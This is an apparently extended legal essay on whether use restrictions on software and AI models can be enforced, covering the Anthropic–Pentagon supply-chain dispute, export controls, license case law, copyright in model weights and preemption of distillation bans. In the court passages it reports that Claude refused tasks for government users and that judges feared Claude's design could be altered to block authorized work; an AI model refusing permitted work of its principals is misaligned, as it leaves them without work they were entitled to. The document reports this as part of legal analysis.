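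OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours of the break. According to the Northern District of California, the agreement allegedly included a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a leaked memo to employees. Amodei was not a neutral judge of a rival's contract. But the quick replacement shows that Anthropic's refusal could keep only its own model out of uses it objected to, because the department could buy another one.

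### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two statutes. Judge Rita Lin, in California, ruled for the company in a preliminary decision on March 26. On April 8 the federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interfering with the military's supply of AI during an active conflict, in a passage quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation*.

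In a final decision on August 27, Lin again ruled for Anthropic, on nearly all its claims. The D.C. Circuit issued its final decision, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), on September 25, with two of three judges ruling for the department.

| | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | A defense procurement law that Congress passed after worrying about attacks on military systems | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
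| Who must pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Whether Anthropic posed it | No. It could not reach or alter a model after delivery | Yes. It trains restrictions into Claude, and these had blocked government users before |
| Why the department acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Whether the process was fair | No. Anthropic should have had a hearing first | Yes. It got prompt notice and a chance to respond |

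The difference in the statutes explains part of the disagreement, since a supplier fits "any person" more easily than "an adversary". But *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) argues that the appeals court read its statute too broadly, relying on a dictionary for key points when Congress's own words described a different kind of threat.

The judges also drew different conclusions from similar facts. The D.C. Circuit noted that Claude had refused tasks for government users. Lin wrote that in one such case, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the agency was using the ordinary commercial model and Anthropic worked to fix the problem. The D.C. Circuit also cited a dispute over whether the contract barred the use of Claude in an ongoing military operation overseas. In Lin's account of what seems to be the same episode, an Anthropic executive asked a contractor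 about the operation, and Amodei then confirmed that the company did not object.

Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, was more worried about later versions of Claude. He wrote that the department reasonably feared Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" to block work the department considered authorized (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Lin had thought testing would address this, because the department and its cloud providers evaluate each new model before anyone uses it. At the May hearing, Katsas and his colleague Neomi Rao had doubted that anyone could predict such a model's behavior, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Rao called it "a fundamental black box". Their worry is reasonable, but it applies to every company's models, as the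 department conceded in California.

The third judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissented. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed it as ongoing in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings in favor of the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. For now the department can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of the work contractors do for it. Lin rejected the much wider ban on doing any business with the company.

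### Who was deciding

The department's position resembles the public-law view. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize a veto over military operations, and Trump said such decisions belonged to the commander in chief. Amodei agreed that private companies don't make military decisions. Thayer, who supported the government in the D.C. Circuit case, argues more calmly in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that a company may criticize the government or decline its business, but that a supplier the military depends on creates operational uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful uses.

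The negotiations give this some support. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders suggested in December that the department could call them in real time to ask for an exception to one of the limits. Anthropic may have meant to offer flexibility, but an officer would have had to phone the company in the middle of an operation. Michael took the suggestion as a demand for a role in approving operations, although Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought anything beyond its usage policy.

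But an "all lawful uses" rule doesn't quite leave the decision to the legislature. Congress had not voted on either of Anthropic's limits. The head of the department that wanted to use the model set the rule in a memo, and that department would normally be the first to judge whether a use was lawful. A court or Congress might later correct the department's judgment, if they found out about it. So the choice was mostly between a company's judgment and its customer's, and Henderson and Lemley's argument for statutes doesn't clearly support either.

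The complaint about one-sided terms also applies poorly to this case, because the department had lawyers, months to negotiate and other suppliers. Anthropic repeatedly offered to help it move to one of them. The argument about accountability applies much better, since voters can remove a president but not Amodei.

The two limits also deserve separate answers. On surveillance, the Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, "which is illegal", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*. If all of it is illegal, the department would have given up nothing by accepting Anthropic's limit, except perhaps the right to decide what counts as mass surveillance. But the limit mattered if some of it is legal. For example, an agency might be allowed to obtain millions of separate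 records about where people go and what they buy. The law hardly needed to forbid combining these records when clerks had to read them one by one, but a model could combine them overnight. The argument that law is slow seems strongest to me here.

Parnell said only that the department did not want to develop autonomous weapons that operated without human involvement, not that autonomous weapons were illegal. Anthropic's case on these weapons rested less on gaps in the law than on its knowledge of its own product. A legislature would have had to ask the company, or test the model, to learn what Anthropic already believed about the model's reliability. But the department could run its own tests, and it might reasonably have concluded that a later model was good enough before Anthropic did.

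Refusing the department's terms could also be expensive. Anthropic told the court that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. The D.C. Circuit ruled that the First Amendment did not protect the company, because the department had excluded it for rejecting a contract term and not for its opinions on AI regulation. In its petition for rehearing, Anthropic argues that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Companies can still refuse under this ruling, but a smaller one might not survive being excluded.

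### Laws that depend on licenses

Lawmakers sometimes use licenses to carry out public law. California's AI Transparency Act requires large AI providers to put hidden markings in the images and other content their systems generate, so that people can identify the content later. A provider that licenses its system must require the licensee, by contract, to keep the marking feature working. If the provider learns that a licensee has disabled the feature, it must revoke the license within 96 hours, and the licensee must then stop using the system.

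Henderson and Lemley doubt this will achieve much for open-weight models. They argue that if the license is unenforceable, people who download the model have little incentive to keep the markings. The act improves on an ordinary pass-through clause in one way, because the statute as well as the contract requires a licensee to stop using the model after a revocation. But the provider must learn what the licensee did before it can revoke the license. And somebody like Cara, who got the model from a friend and never accepted a license, may not be a licensee.

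The European Union gives developers a reason to leave some terms out of their licenses, whereas California makes them add one. The EU's AI Act excuses developers of open-source models from some documentation duties, unless a model is powerful enough to pose what the act calls systemic risk. In July 2025 the European Commission published guidelines on which licenses qualify. Licenses that allow only research or non-commercial use do not, nor do licenses with a user cap like the one in Meta's Llama 4 license.

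### Rules that bypass the license

A direct legal rule applies to people whether or not they have accepted a license. The EU's ban on "nudification" apps, which make fake nude pictures of real people, began to apply in December 2026. An app's maker can't escape the ban by using a copy of an image model with the license removed. The ban also settles in advance who decides whether somebody has broken the rule, which license terms usually leave open. Regulators still have to find the maker, who may be abroad, but a model developer enforcing a license would have the same problem and less power to solve it.

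Export controls are another kind of direct rule. They restrict who may receive a model instead of what people do with it. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a government license to export two of its most capable models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. Anthropic hosted both models and could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it disabled them for all its customers worldwide (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Public law was much blunter here than most use restrictions, though it was not slow. Any American hospital using the models lost access along with the people the government was worried about. The government also acted through an agency's letter, without the public debate that makes legislation attractive to Henderson and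 Lemley.

Anthropic could obey at once only because it had not published the weights. For open-weight models, Khawam argues, export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. An order to withhold weights before release could be one, at least for developers within the government's reach. The order would not affect a comparable model that a Chinese company had already put online, and it would keep the weights from hospitals as well as from malware writers.

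## Whether courts enforce use restrictions on software

Export controls apply to people whether or not they agreed to them, but a license has little effect unless a court will enforce it. American courts have enforced many terms in software licenses, including a ban on commercial use. Most of the cases were about attribution, money or competition. They show fairly clearly which clauses give a licensor a strong claim, and bans on harmful uses usually don't.

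### A missing notice

Robert Jacobsen managed a volunteer project that wrote DecoderPro, a free program for setting up the chips in model trains. Its license, the Artistic License, let anyone copy, change and distribute the files, provided that they put a notice in each changed file and did one of four other things, such as publishing their changes. Matthew Katzer's company sold a competing program. The company admitted that its program had included parts of DecoderPro. The program left out the authors' names, the copyright notices and any description of the changes.

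The trial court refused to order the company to stop. It thought the license was so broad that leaving out the notice could only be a breach of contract. Judge Hochberg disagreed on appeal in *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), because the license called its terms conditions and gave permission "provided that" users met them. In California contract law, "provided that" normally creates a condition. The notices also served a practical purpose by leading people who received a changed copy back to the original project, where they might contribute.

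Katzer's company argued that Jacobsen had no economic interest to protect because he gave the program away. Hochberg answered that free distribution can bring a programmer market share, a reputation and improvements from strangers. This reasoning helps anyone who licenses free software, whatever the terms.

The wording mattered. Brooks Pierce's *Federal Circuit Says "Open Source" Licenses Are Enforceable Under Copyright Law* notes that in an earlier case under New York law, *Graham v. James* (1998), the court had treated a duty to credit the author as a mere covenant.

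Jacobsen wanted an infringement claim mainly because it made an early injunction easier to get. At the time, courts in the western states presumed that infringement caused irreparable harm, but they didn't presume this for a breach of contract. But later in 2008 the U.S. Supreme Court tightened the standard for early injunctions in an unrelated case, and the trial court again denied Jacobsen an injunction because he had not shown that he was likely to suffer real harm. The parties settled in 2010, with Katzer's side agreeing to pay $100,000 and accepting a permanent injunction.

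### A forbidden game bot

MDY Industries sold Glider, a program that played World of Warcraft for people while they were away from their computers. By September 2008 it had sold 120,000 licenses and taken in $3.5 million. Blizzard's terms of use for the game prohibited bots like Glider. Blizzard argued that players who used a bot infringed its copyright whenever their computers copied the game into memory, and that MDY was liable for helping them. The trial court agreed and entered a $6.5 million judgment on this and Blizzard's other claims.

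The Ninth Circuit rejected the copyright argument because nothing in the terms made permission to play depend on avoiding bots. Under Delaware law, which governed the agreement, courts read an ambiguous term as a promise where possible, because someone who breaks a condition may lose everything the contract gave them. Blizzard had titled the section "Limitations on Your Use of the Service", but that title did not make the promises under it conditions.

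Making the restriction a true condition of the license would not have helped Blizzard. Proskauer's *Ninth Circuit Rules on License Conditions versus Contract Covenants* (2011) explains that the court also required a "nexus" between the violation and copyright's exclusive rights. Using Glider lacked that nexus because Glider neither copied nor altered the game. Without this requirement, a software company could turn anything it disliked into copyright infringement by making the license conditional on users not doing it. The court made an allowance for unpaid fees because payment is so central to commercial licenses.

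Blizzard had also built a program called Warden to detect bots and ban players who used them, and MDY had altered Glider to avoid detection. The Ninth Circuit upheld MDY's liability under a separate law against selling tools that get around technical barriers to copyrighted works. It sent back for trial the claim that MDY had wrongly interfered with Blizzard's contracts. Blizzard's technical barrier therefore gave it a firmer claim than the ban in its terms did, but a developer who posts a program for anyone to download usually has no such barrier.

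### Three clauses, one test

The Ninth Circuit didn't have to follow the decision in Jacobsen's case, which came from the Federal Circuit, but the two courts' decisions are consistent. Katzer's company had copied, changed and distributed the files, which copyright reserves to the owner, while players who ran Glider had only played the game in a way Blizzard prohibited. Together the decisions give a three-step test.

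1. Does the license make permission depend on the term? "Provided that" usually does this, and "you agree not to" usually doesn't.
2. Does breaking the term involve copying, changing or distributing the work? If the answer to both questions is yes, the licensor can sue for infringement.
3. If either answer is no, did the user agree to a promise that is clear enough for a court to apply? If so, the licensor can sue for breach of contract.

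| Clause | Is it a condition? | Does breaking it involve a reserved act? | Likely claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Keep this notice" | Yes, after words like "provided that" | Yes, when somebody distributes a copy without the notice | Infringement |
| "Not for nuclear facilities" | Depends on the wording | No, when somebody only runs the program | Breach of contract, or nothing |
| "Shall be used for Good, not Evil" | Arguably | Usually not | A weak contract claim |

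The notice clause is simply Jacobsen's case again.

The nuclear clause in the BSD No Nuclear License may contain no promise, but the one in Sun's 1996 license does. Even if Sun had used "provided that" to make that promise a condition, a plant operator who ran the program on the cooling pumps would be like the reader who goes on to the last ten pages of the book, which breaches the license but does not infringe the copyright. However, Sun also forbade redistributing the software for nuclear purposes. A contractor who sold copies to the plant would be distributing them, so Sun might have had an infringement claim against the contractor but not against the plant.

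The third clause comes from the JSON license, where it follows the words "subject to the following conditions", so it is a better candidate for a condition than Blizzard's ban on bots. But most evil that people do with a program doesn't involve making or distributing unauthorized copies of it. If the clause is treated as a contract term, a judge would have to decide what evil is, and may decline to enforce a promise that indefinite.

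Under this test, an ethical licensor has a stronger case when restricting what people build and distribute than when restricting private use. For example, Hacktivismo bans surveillance code in modified versions, and modifying a program is one of the acts copyright reserves to its owner. If Ana wrote a similar condition, and a company added a driver-tracking feature to her vehicle counter and published the result, she could probably sue for infringement. She would have a much weaker claim against a police force that ran the program unchanged. Version 3.0 of the Hippocratic License is even further from copyright, since a firm can violate it through purchases unrelated to the software, such as buying pallets.

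The Ninth Circuit's decisions bind federal courts in only nine western states, though these include California. An appeals court elsewhere could reject the nexus requirement and let Ana treat any use she forbids as infringement. It would then have to explain why the same rule shouldn't let a software company forbid customers to criticize its product.

### When a promise is enough

A licensor who fails the first two steps can still win on the third. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, enforced a use restriction under contract law alone.

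ProCD spent more than $10 million combining over 3,000 telephone directories into a database. It charged consumers about $150 and commercial users more, and the consumer license allowed only noncommercial use. Matthew Zeidenberg bought a consumer copy and started a company that sold access to the listings online for less than ProCD charged. The court assumed that copyright did not protect the listings themselves, so ProCD had to rely on the license to stop him.

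Judge Frank Easterbrook ruled that the license bound Zeidenberg even though he couldn't read it until he had opened the box. The program displayed the terms on the screen and would not continue until he accepted them, and he could have returned it for a refund. Easterbrook also thought the restriction benefited consumers, because ProCD would probably raise the price for everyone if it could not keep commercial users from using the cheap version. Vendors generally make the same argument for market limits. He held that federal copyright law did not displace the contract, but other courts have since differed on that point.

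This is the best American precedent for a use restriction on software, but an ethical licensor would have a harder case. Zeidenberg had to accept the terms to run the program, while someone who downloads free code may never open the license file. His sales also competed directly with ProCD's. Easterbrook noted that the license would not affect a person who found a copy on the street, which is roughly Cara's position.

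In 2014 a German court, the Higher Regional Court of Cologne, was less willing to enforce a similar term. A photographer had published a picture under a Creative Commons license, a standard license for creative works, that allowed only noncommercial use, and the public broadcaster Deutschlandradio had put the picture on its website. The court found "noncommercial" ambiguous and allowed the broadcaster's use, because German law interprets an ambiguous standard term against the party that supplied it. The photographer still won an injunction because the broadcaster had cropped out the credit, but the court awarded no damages, since the photographer charged nothing for noncommercial use. Although the case concerned a picture rather than a program, it fits the American pattern, in which the duty to give credit is easier to enforce than the limit on use.

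### Clauses that suppress competition

Copyright owners can also lose their claim if their license restricts customers too much. Lasercomb sold software for designing the steel dies that cut cardboard into boxes. Its standard license forbade customers to write or sell any competing die-making software for 99 years. One customer, Holiday Steel, defeated the copy protection and made extra copies, then sold a program copied almost entirely from Lasercomb's.

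In *Lasercomb America v. Reynolds* (1990), the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for several mid-Atlantic states, nevertheless refused to enforce the copyright. The court held that Lasercomb had misused its copyright, which covered only its own code, by using it to stop people from writing different code. Holiday Steel could raise this defense even though it had never signed the 99-year clause. Lasercomb kept its fraud claim and could sue over later infringements once it ended the misuse.

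A ban on torture or harassment doesn't keep anyone from writing a rival program, so copyright misuse is mainly a danger for commercial restrictions. But if a developer puts ethical and commercial restrictions in one license and a court finds that a ban on competing is misuse, the developer may be unable to enforce the copyright against anyone, including people who broke the ethical terms.

### Removing an added restriction

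Some licensees delete a restriction rather than argue that it is unenforceable. PureThink, a consulting company run by John Mark Suhy, did this with a license from the database company Neo4j.

Neo4j had offered one edition of its database under either a commercial license or the free AGPL. In May 2018 it replaced the AGPL with a stricter license that combined the AGPL's terms with an addition called the Commons Clause. According to the Northern District of California (2021), people who had not paid could no longer resell the software or sell certain support services. PureThink removed the clause, relying on an AGPL passage that lets recipients remove "further restrictions". Suhy's side promoted a version called ONgDB as free and open source.

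The court sided with Neo4j because the AGPL's ban on further restrictions applies to "you", meaning the licensee and not the owner. In a passage that the Open Source Initiative quotes, the court added that any other reading would limit the owner's right to license its work as it chose.

The appeals court agreed in 2022 and held that calling ONgDB "free and open-source" was literally false. But as Mitchell (2022) stresses, the court marked its decision as not for publication, so later courts needn't follow it. The dispute was also mainly about false advertising, and neither ruling decided whether Neo4j could use the clause to stop somebody from selling support.

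The text of the license gives PureThink an argument. In *Neo4j, Inc. v. PureThink, LLC* (2023), the Northern District of California itself describes the license as letting a user who receives the database with a further restriction remove that restriction. It would be odd to give recipients this right but exempt restrictions added by the owner, who is the person most likely to add them. But an owner who writes two contradictory terms presumably meant the specific one to have some effect.

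After a trial in 2024, the court ordered Suhy's side to pay almost $600,000, and the defendants appealed. Software Freedom Conservancy's *SFC Files Amicus Brief in Support of Users' Rights under AGPLv3§7* (2025) supports the right to remove restrictions even when the original licensor added them. The Free Software Foundation (2025) filed a brief that March to correct what it called misstatements by Neo4j about the foundation and its license. The appeals court does not appear to have ruled by late 2026. If it affirms, a developer who adds an ethical clause to the AGPL will have a better chance of keeping it there, even though the foundation considers such restrictions unethical.

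### Whether outsiders can sue

In all these cases, the party alleging a violation owned the work or had licensed it to others. In 2018 the Software Freedom Conservancy bought a Vizio television containing GPL-licensed programs and asked for their source code. It found the answers inadequate and in 2021 sued Vizio in a California state court as an ordinary customer. The Conservancy asked the court to treat it as a third-party beneficiary, meaning someone who is not a party to a contract but whom the contract was meant to benefit.

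The GPL gives this argument some support. The Orange County Superior Court (2025) quotes an option in the license under which a company that ships a program without its source code must offer that code to "any third party" for at least three years. In December 2023 the court let the contract claim proceed and ruled that copyright law did not displace it, according to DLA Piper's *SFC v. Vizio survives motion for summary judgment on third-party beneficiary issue* (2024).

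The Conservancy also makes a simpler argument, that a direct contract formed when Vizio's televisions displayed an offer to supply source code and the Conservancy's systems administrator, Paul Visscher, asked for it. Software Freedom Conservancy's *Judge Issues Tentative Ruling in Favor of SFC* reports that Judge Sandy Leal was at first inclined to accept this argument and to reject the beneficiary argument mainly on procedural grounds. But in February 2026 Leal left both for a jury. Baker Botts' *When Consumers Enforce Open Source* (2026) explains that the parties disputed who had made the request and when, and that the evidence about what the license was intended to do conflicted.

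Vizio won a narrower point in December 2025. Leal ruled that version 2 of the GPL does not require a manufacturer to let customers reinstall modified code and keep the television working. The Conservancy replied that it had never asked for a guarantee that modified televisions would work.

Leal removed the trial from the January calendar because an older case needed more time, according to Kühn (2026) in *Some Unfortunate Delays in our Struggle for Copyleft Justice*. PPC Land's *The Vizio open source trial* gives the new date as August 10, 2026. There seems to be no published verdict yet.

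A win for the Conservancy would only partly help the people a license is supposed to protect. A television buyer wants source code that the GPL requires the manufacturer to provide, but the colleague who received abusive messages from D wants D to stop, and the OpenRAIL license never mentions victims. Version 3.0 of the Hippocratic License gives victims an explicit right to sue, so they would not have to infer one as the Conservancy does, but they would still have to show that the company had accepted the license.

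### What a licensor can win

The choice between a condition and a covenant matters mostly because of the remedies.

| Remedy | If the violation infringes copyright | If it only breaks a promise |
|---|---|---|
| Injunction | Possible, if the owner shows harm that money can't repair | Possible, but only against somebody who agreed to the terms |
| Statutory damages | Usually $750 to $30,000 per work, and up to $150,000 for willful infringement | None |
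| Compensation | The owner's loss and the infringer's profits | The licensor's loss |
| Termination | Further copying needs new permission | Depends on the license and how serious the breach is |

A developer who gives software away can seek statutory damages without proving a loss, but US law generally allows them only if the owner registered the copyright before the infringement began, and volunteers often don't register. A license could instead set a sum owed for each violation, though courts refuse to enforce a sum that is really a penalty.

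Ethical licensors usually want an injunction, and courts can order one for breach of contract too. ProCD sued to stop Zeidenberg from selling the listings, not just to be paid for them. In Vizio's case, Baker Botts expects that actual harm may be hard to prove, since the Conservancy wants to promote open source rather than recover money. The court could still order Vizio to deliver the code. A judge can easily check compliance with that kind of order, but would find it harder to check whether a company has stopped using a program for evil.

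Termination may offer a way around the Ninth Circuit's test. Blizzard's agreement let it end the license of a player who broke the rules, after which the player had to destroy the game. If Ana's license ended as soon as Ben tracked a driver, she could argue that every later copy he made was unlicensed, even though the tracking itself did not infringe her copyright. A court might accept this, because Ben would be copying without any license rather than exceeding the limits of one. Or it might see an attempt to turn conduct Ana disfavors into infringement indirectly. Ben could also answer that he owns his copy and needs no license to run it.

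### The missing ethical case

No court seems to have ruled on whether an ethical use clause is enforceable. ProCD v. Zeidenberg comes closest, but it involved a restriction on commercial use and a seller that was losing customers.

A published appeals court decision would settle part of the question if it involved a company that knew of such a license, altered the program for a forbidden purpose and distributed the result. Copyright reserves those acts to the owner, so the court could not resolve the case the way the Ninth Circuit resolved Blizzard's. It would have to decide whether an owner may, for moral reasons, withhold permission to adapt a program, and whether the forbidden purpose was clear enough to enforce.

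But in most misuse, as in Ben's case, somebody accepts a license, runs the program unchanged and does harm with it. The licensor would probably have to sue for breach of contract, and the most important ruling would be on the remedy. If the court granted an injunction to a licensor who had lost no money, ethical clauses would bind companies that accept them about as firmly as ProCD's terms bound Zeidenberg. If it awarded only the licensor's financial loss, Ben could keep tracking drivers even if Ana won her case.

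## Whether the same law reaches model weights and outputs

Ana owns the copyright in her vehicle counter, but a developer who publishes model weights may own nothing that copyright protects. The developer would then have to rely on a contract, which federal copyright law may override. Henderson and Lemley examine these problems and conclude that most AI use restrictions would be hard to enforce in the United States. No court seems to have ruled on such a restriction yet, so their conclusion rests largely on cases about other things, like song lyrics and social media posts.

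### What a developer might own

American copyright requires a human author. In guidance from March 2023, the US Copyright Office gave the example of a user who asks an AI system for a poem about copyright law in the style of Shakespeare. The system determines the rhymes and the words, so the user hasn't written the poem. The Office compared the prompt to instructions given to a commissioned artist. It will still register what a person adds, such as the arrangement of AI-generated pictures in a graphic novel. Federal courts agreed in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* that an author must be human, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case, as Karim (2026) notes in *Stealing the mind of a machine*.

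If an output has an author, it is the user, not the developer. Developers rarely claim otherwise. OpenAI assigns its users whatever rights it has in the output, and Anthropic does the same for users who comply with its terms. Withholding that assignment is a weak threat against users who break the terms, because the developer probably has no rights to assign.

The people who train a model choose its data and methods, but an automated process sets the billions of numbers that make up its weights. Henderson and Lemley think trainers may have even less direct control over those numbers than a user has over a picture made from a prompt. Copyright also excludes any process, system or method of operation, and weights are in effect a procedure for turning an input into an output. *Shadow Derivatives* (McCabe, 2026) cites the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein, who argues that people use source code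 to express ideas to each other, whereas weights only instruct a machine.

Henderson and Lemley distinguish model weights from compiled programs, which copyright protects even though they too are just numbers for a machine. A compiler translates something a programmer wrote, whereas weights are not a translation of any text that a person wrote.

A developer might instead claim that the weights are a compilation of the training data. American law protects a compilation only if somebody selected or arranged the contents creatively, and taking everything on the web is not a creative selection. Many developers start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and filter it automatically. A developer could also write some text itself, train the model to memorize it, and argue that anyone who copies the weights copies the text. But authors who are suing AI companies already argue that models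 contain copies of their books, so the developer would be supporting their case.

Copyright probably protects the software that runs the model, at least if people wrote it, but users can run most open-weight models with other software. Henderson and Lemley expect that if a developer designed weights that only its own program could read, others would write a compatible program. They think this would be lawful under *Google v. Oracle* (2021), in which the U.S. Supreme Court found that Google's copying of part of Java's programming interface was fair use.

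### Whether anyone agreed to the terms

Without copyright, a developer needs a contract, and American courts readily accept online contracts. Henderson and Lemley describe a 2025 decision in which the Ninth Circuit distinguished three kinds of online agreement. Under a "clickwrap" agreement, the user must click to accept the terms, and courts enforce it. A "browsewrap" agreement is only posted somewhere on the site and binds nobody. A "sign-in wrap" falls between the two, with a notice near the button that anyone who continues accepts the terms.

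AI companies now mostly meet this standard. Newman and Sawicki found terms attached to every tool they studied. Anthropic requires people to accept its terms when they open an account, and people who download Llama or Stable Diffusion from the official pages must click to agree.

Some people who use a model may never have agreed to its terms. In October 2024, people could use a version of ChatGPT without logging in. One page for trying Stable Diffusion displayed no terms. People also regularly upload copies of open-weight models with the license changed or missing, and anyone who downloads such a copy has not agreed to the original license.

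A company's terms may be valid and still not cover what happened. In 2024 a federal court in California rejected Meta's contract claim against Bright Data, a company that collects data from websites. Bright Data had gathered public Facebook and Instagram posts, which it could do without logging in to an account subject to Meta's terms.

### When copyright law overrides a contract

Even a user who agreed to the terms can argue preemption, meaning that federal copyright law displaces the developer's claim under state contract law. This argument has two versions. Express preemption comes from the text of the Copyright Act, which displaces state-law rights that are "equivalent to" copyright. To decide whether a right is equivalent, most courts ask whether the state claim requires an extra element that makes it different in kind from an infringement claim. Conflict preemption applies when enforcing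 state law would obstruct what Congress was trying to achieve.

Both versions of preemption can apply to material that copyright doesn't protect. If Congress left facts free for everyone to copy, a state can't give somebody exclusive rights in them. AI developers may therefore have neither copyright nor exclusive rights under state law, because their weights and outputs could lack the human authorship that copyright requires but still fall within its subject matter for preemption. Henderson and Lemley think machine-made text does fall within that subject matter, but they acknowledge that no court has decided the question.

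Three cases show how far courts disagree.

In ProCD v. Zeidenberg, the telephone directory case, the Seventh Circuit came close to exempting all contracts from copyright preemption. Judge Easterbrook reasoned that copyright binds the whole world, while a contract binds only the people who made it, so the two are not equivalent. Almost any contract passes this test, since every contract involves an agreement. Many courts have followed him, but he did not discuss conflict preemption, although the parties had raised it.

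The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, took a different view in *ML Genius v. Google* (2022). Genius runs a website where fans transcribe song lyrics. It accused Google of obtaining its transcriptions through another company and drawing visitors away from its site by displaying them in search results. Because Genius did not own the lyrics, it could not sue for infringement, so it sued for breach of its terms of service. The court held that copyright law preempted the claim because Genius was trying to control reproduction and derivative use, which the Copyright Act already governs.

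*X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024) turned on conflict preemption. Bright Data had collected public posts from X, formerly Twitter, and sold the data. X's users own their posts and give X only a non-exclusive license. Judge William Alsup, of the federal trial court in northern California, wrote that X was trying to "entrench its own private copyright system". He gave three reasons for rejecting its claims:

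- X wanted to exclude others from posts it had no right to exclude them from.
- Its terms would have eliminated fair use, the rule that allows some copying without permission.
- They would also have locked up material that Congress left free, such as user names and counts of likes.

The second reason has some support in the statute because, as *Contractual Override* (2025) points out, a copyright owner's exclusive rights are subject to the exceptions that follow them. Alsup limited his ruling. He was not concerned with contracts negotiated between sophisticated parties, and he thought state privacy laws should survive because they serve a different purpose.

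The parties settled in June 2025, so no appeals court reviewed the decision, according to Variant's August 2026 analysis, *License to Distill*. Variant is an investment firm that sees distillation as a check on the largest AI companies.

Another judge of the same court has since viewed contract claims more favorably, in a case against an AI company. Reddit sued Anthropic in June 2025 for collecting Reddit users' posts in breach of the site's user agreement. Anthropic moved the case to federal court and argued that Reddit's claims were really about copyright. A lawyer quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Tries to Keep Reddit Scraping Row in Federal Court* thought Reddit wanted to avoid a copyright case because it would be harder to win.

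On March 30, 2026, Judge Trina Thompson sent Reddit's case against Anthropic back to state court. She held that Reddit's allegations "go beyond merely copying", as quoted in Crowell & Moring's *Northern District of California Court Holds State Tort and Contract Claims Not Preempted by Federal Copyright Act*. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2026), she accepted that Reddit's content was the kind of material copyright covers, but found that the user agreement imposed duties copyright does not. Her ruling settles preemption only for deciding which court hears the case, and Variant reports that Anthropic has raised the argument again in state court.

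### Which terms are most likely to survive

Henderson and Lemley expect preemption to affect some use restrictions much more than others. The table shows how the reasoning of the three cases applies to the main kinds of restriction.

| Term | Following ProCD | Following ML Genius | Following X Corp. |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training of competing models | Probably survives | Probably preempted | Probably preempted |
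| Noncommercial use only | Survives | At risk if the forbidden use is a form of copying | Uncertain |
| No harassment or disinformation | Survives | Fair chance, because the purpose of the use matters | Uncertain, but better than the others |

Bans on distillation are the weakest of these restrictions because they closely resemble Genius's terms. An AI company that doesn't own the text its model produces is telling users how they may copy it and what they may build from it. All three of Alsup's objections also apply, and the second is especially awkward for companies that rely on fair use to defend their own training. Karim compares distillation to a student taking careful notes at public lectures and later teaching a shorter course, having learned from the professor without copying anything the law protects.

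Antitrust law may also help the distiller. A company can usually refuse to deal with a rival, but courts are more suspicious of one that deals only with customers who promise not to compete. In *Crowder v. LinkedIn* (2024), a federal court let a lawsuit proceed against LinkedIn for allegedly offering special access to its data on such terms. Variant adds that a distiller would have to prove harm to competition overall, which could be difficult when the distiller can choose among several AI companies.

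Still, the case against distillation bans is less certain than the table may suggest. Variant notes that courts have preempted contract claims in only a minority of cases, and that most have enforced bans on reverse engineering software. The leading decisions against enforcement involved free public websites. A business that pays for access to a model and negotiates its contract looks more like the sophisticated parties Alsup left out of his ruling. A distillation ban might therefore bind a large corporate customer but not someone using a free chatbot.

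Noncommercial terms are easier to defend because they resemble a requirement to pay for commercial use, and courts seldom find a promise to pay preempted. But Judge Alsup counted X's desire for payment against the company. A developer that only wanted to be paid could also set a price instead of barring commercial use.

Responsible-use terms are the most likely to survive copyright preemption because they usually concern something other than copying. A ban on impersonation, for example, protects privacy and people's control over their own likeness. Henderson and Lemley imagine a group running a disinformation campaign by pasting social media posts into ChatGPT and posting its replies. The group copies text at every step, but OpenAI could argue that its complaint is about the deception and the damage to its own reputation. They compare this to a case in which Abercrombie & Fitch used a photograph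 of surfers in its advertising. Copyright did not preempt the surfers' claim, because the company had gone well beyond republishing the picture.

Some terms on the responsible-use lists would be more likely to be preempted. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, once warned users that if they knowingly infringed somebody's intellectual property and this cost the company money, it would recover the money from them. A lawsuit under that term would be largely about copying, so Henderson and Lemley think it would resemble the claims courts preempted in the Genius and X cases. Midjourney has dropped the warning, but Newman and Sawicki found that nearly all the tools they studied had terms requiring users to compensate the provider for breaking promises about copyright.

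Companies therefore have the most to gain from enforcing the terms that courts are least likely to uphold. Courts are more likely to uphold a ban on harassment, but the developer must still show that the harasser agreed to the ban and that the breach caused a loss.

### The harasser at the end of the chain

In the earlier example, a university lab, A, released a language model under the BigScience license. Company B fine-tuned it, C built B's version into an app for playwrights, and D used the app to send abusive messages to a former colleague. In the first version of this example, B and C passed the restrictions on, and each recipient clicked to accept them.

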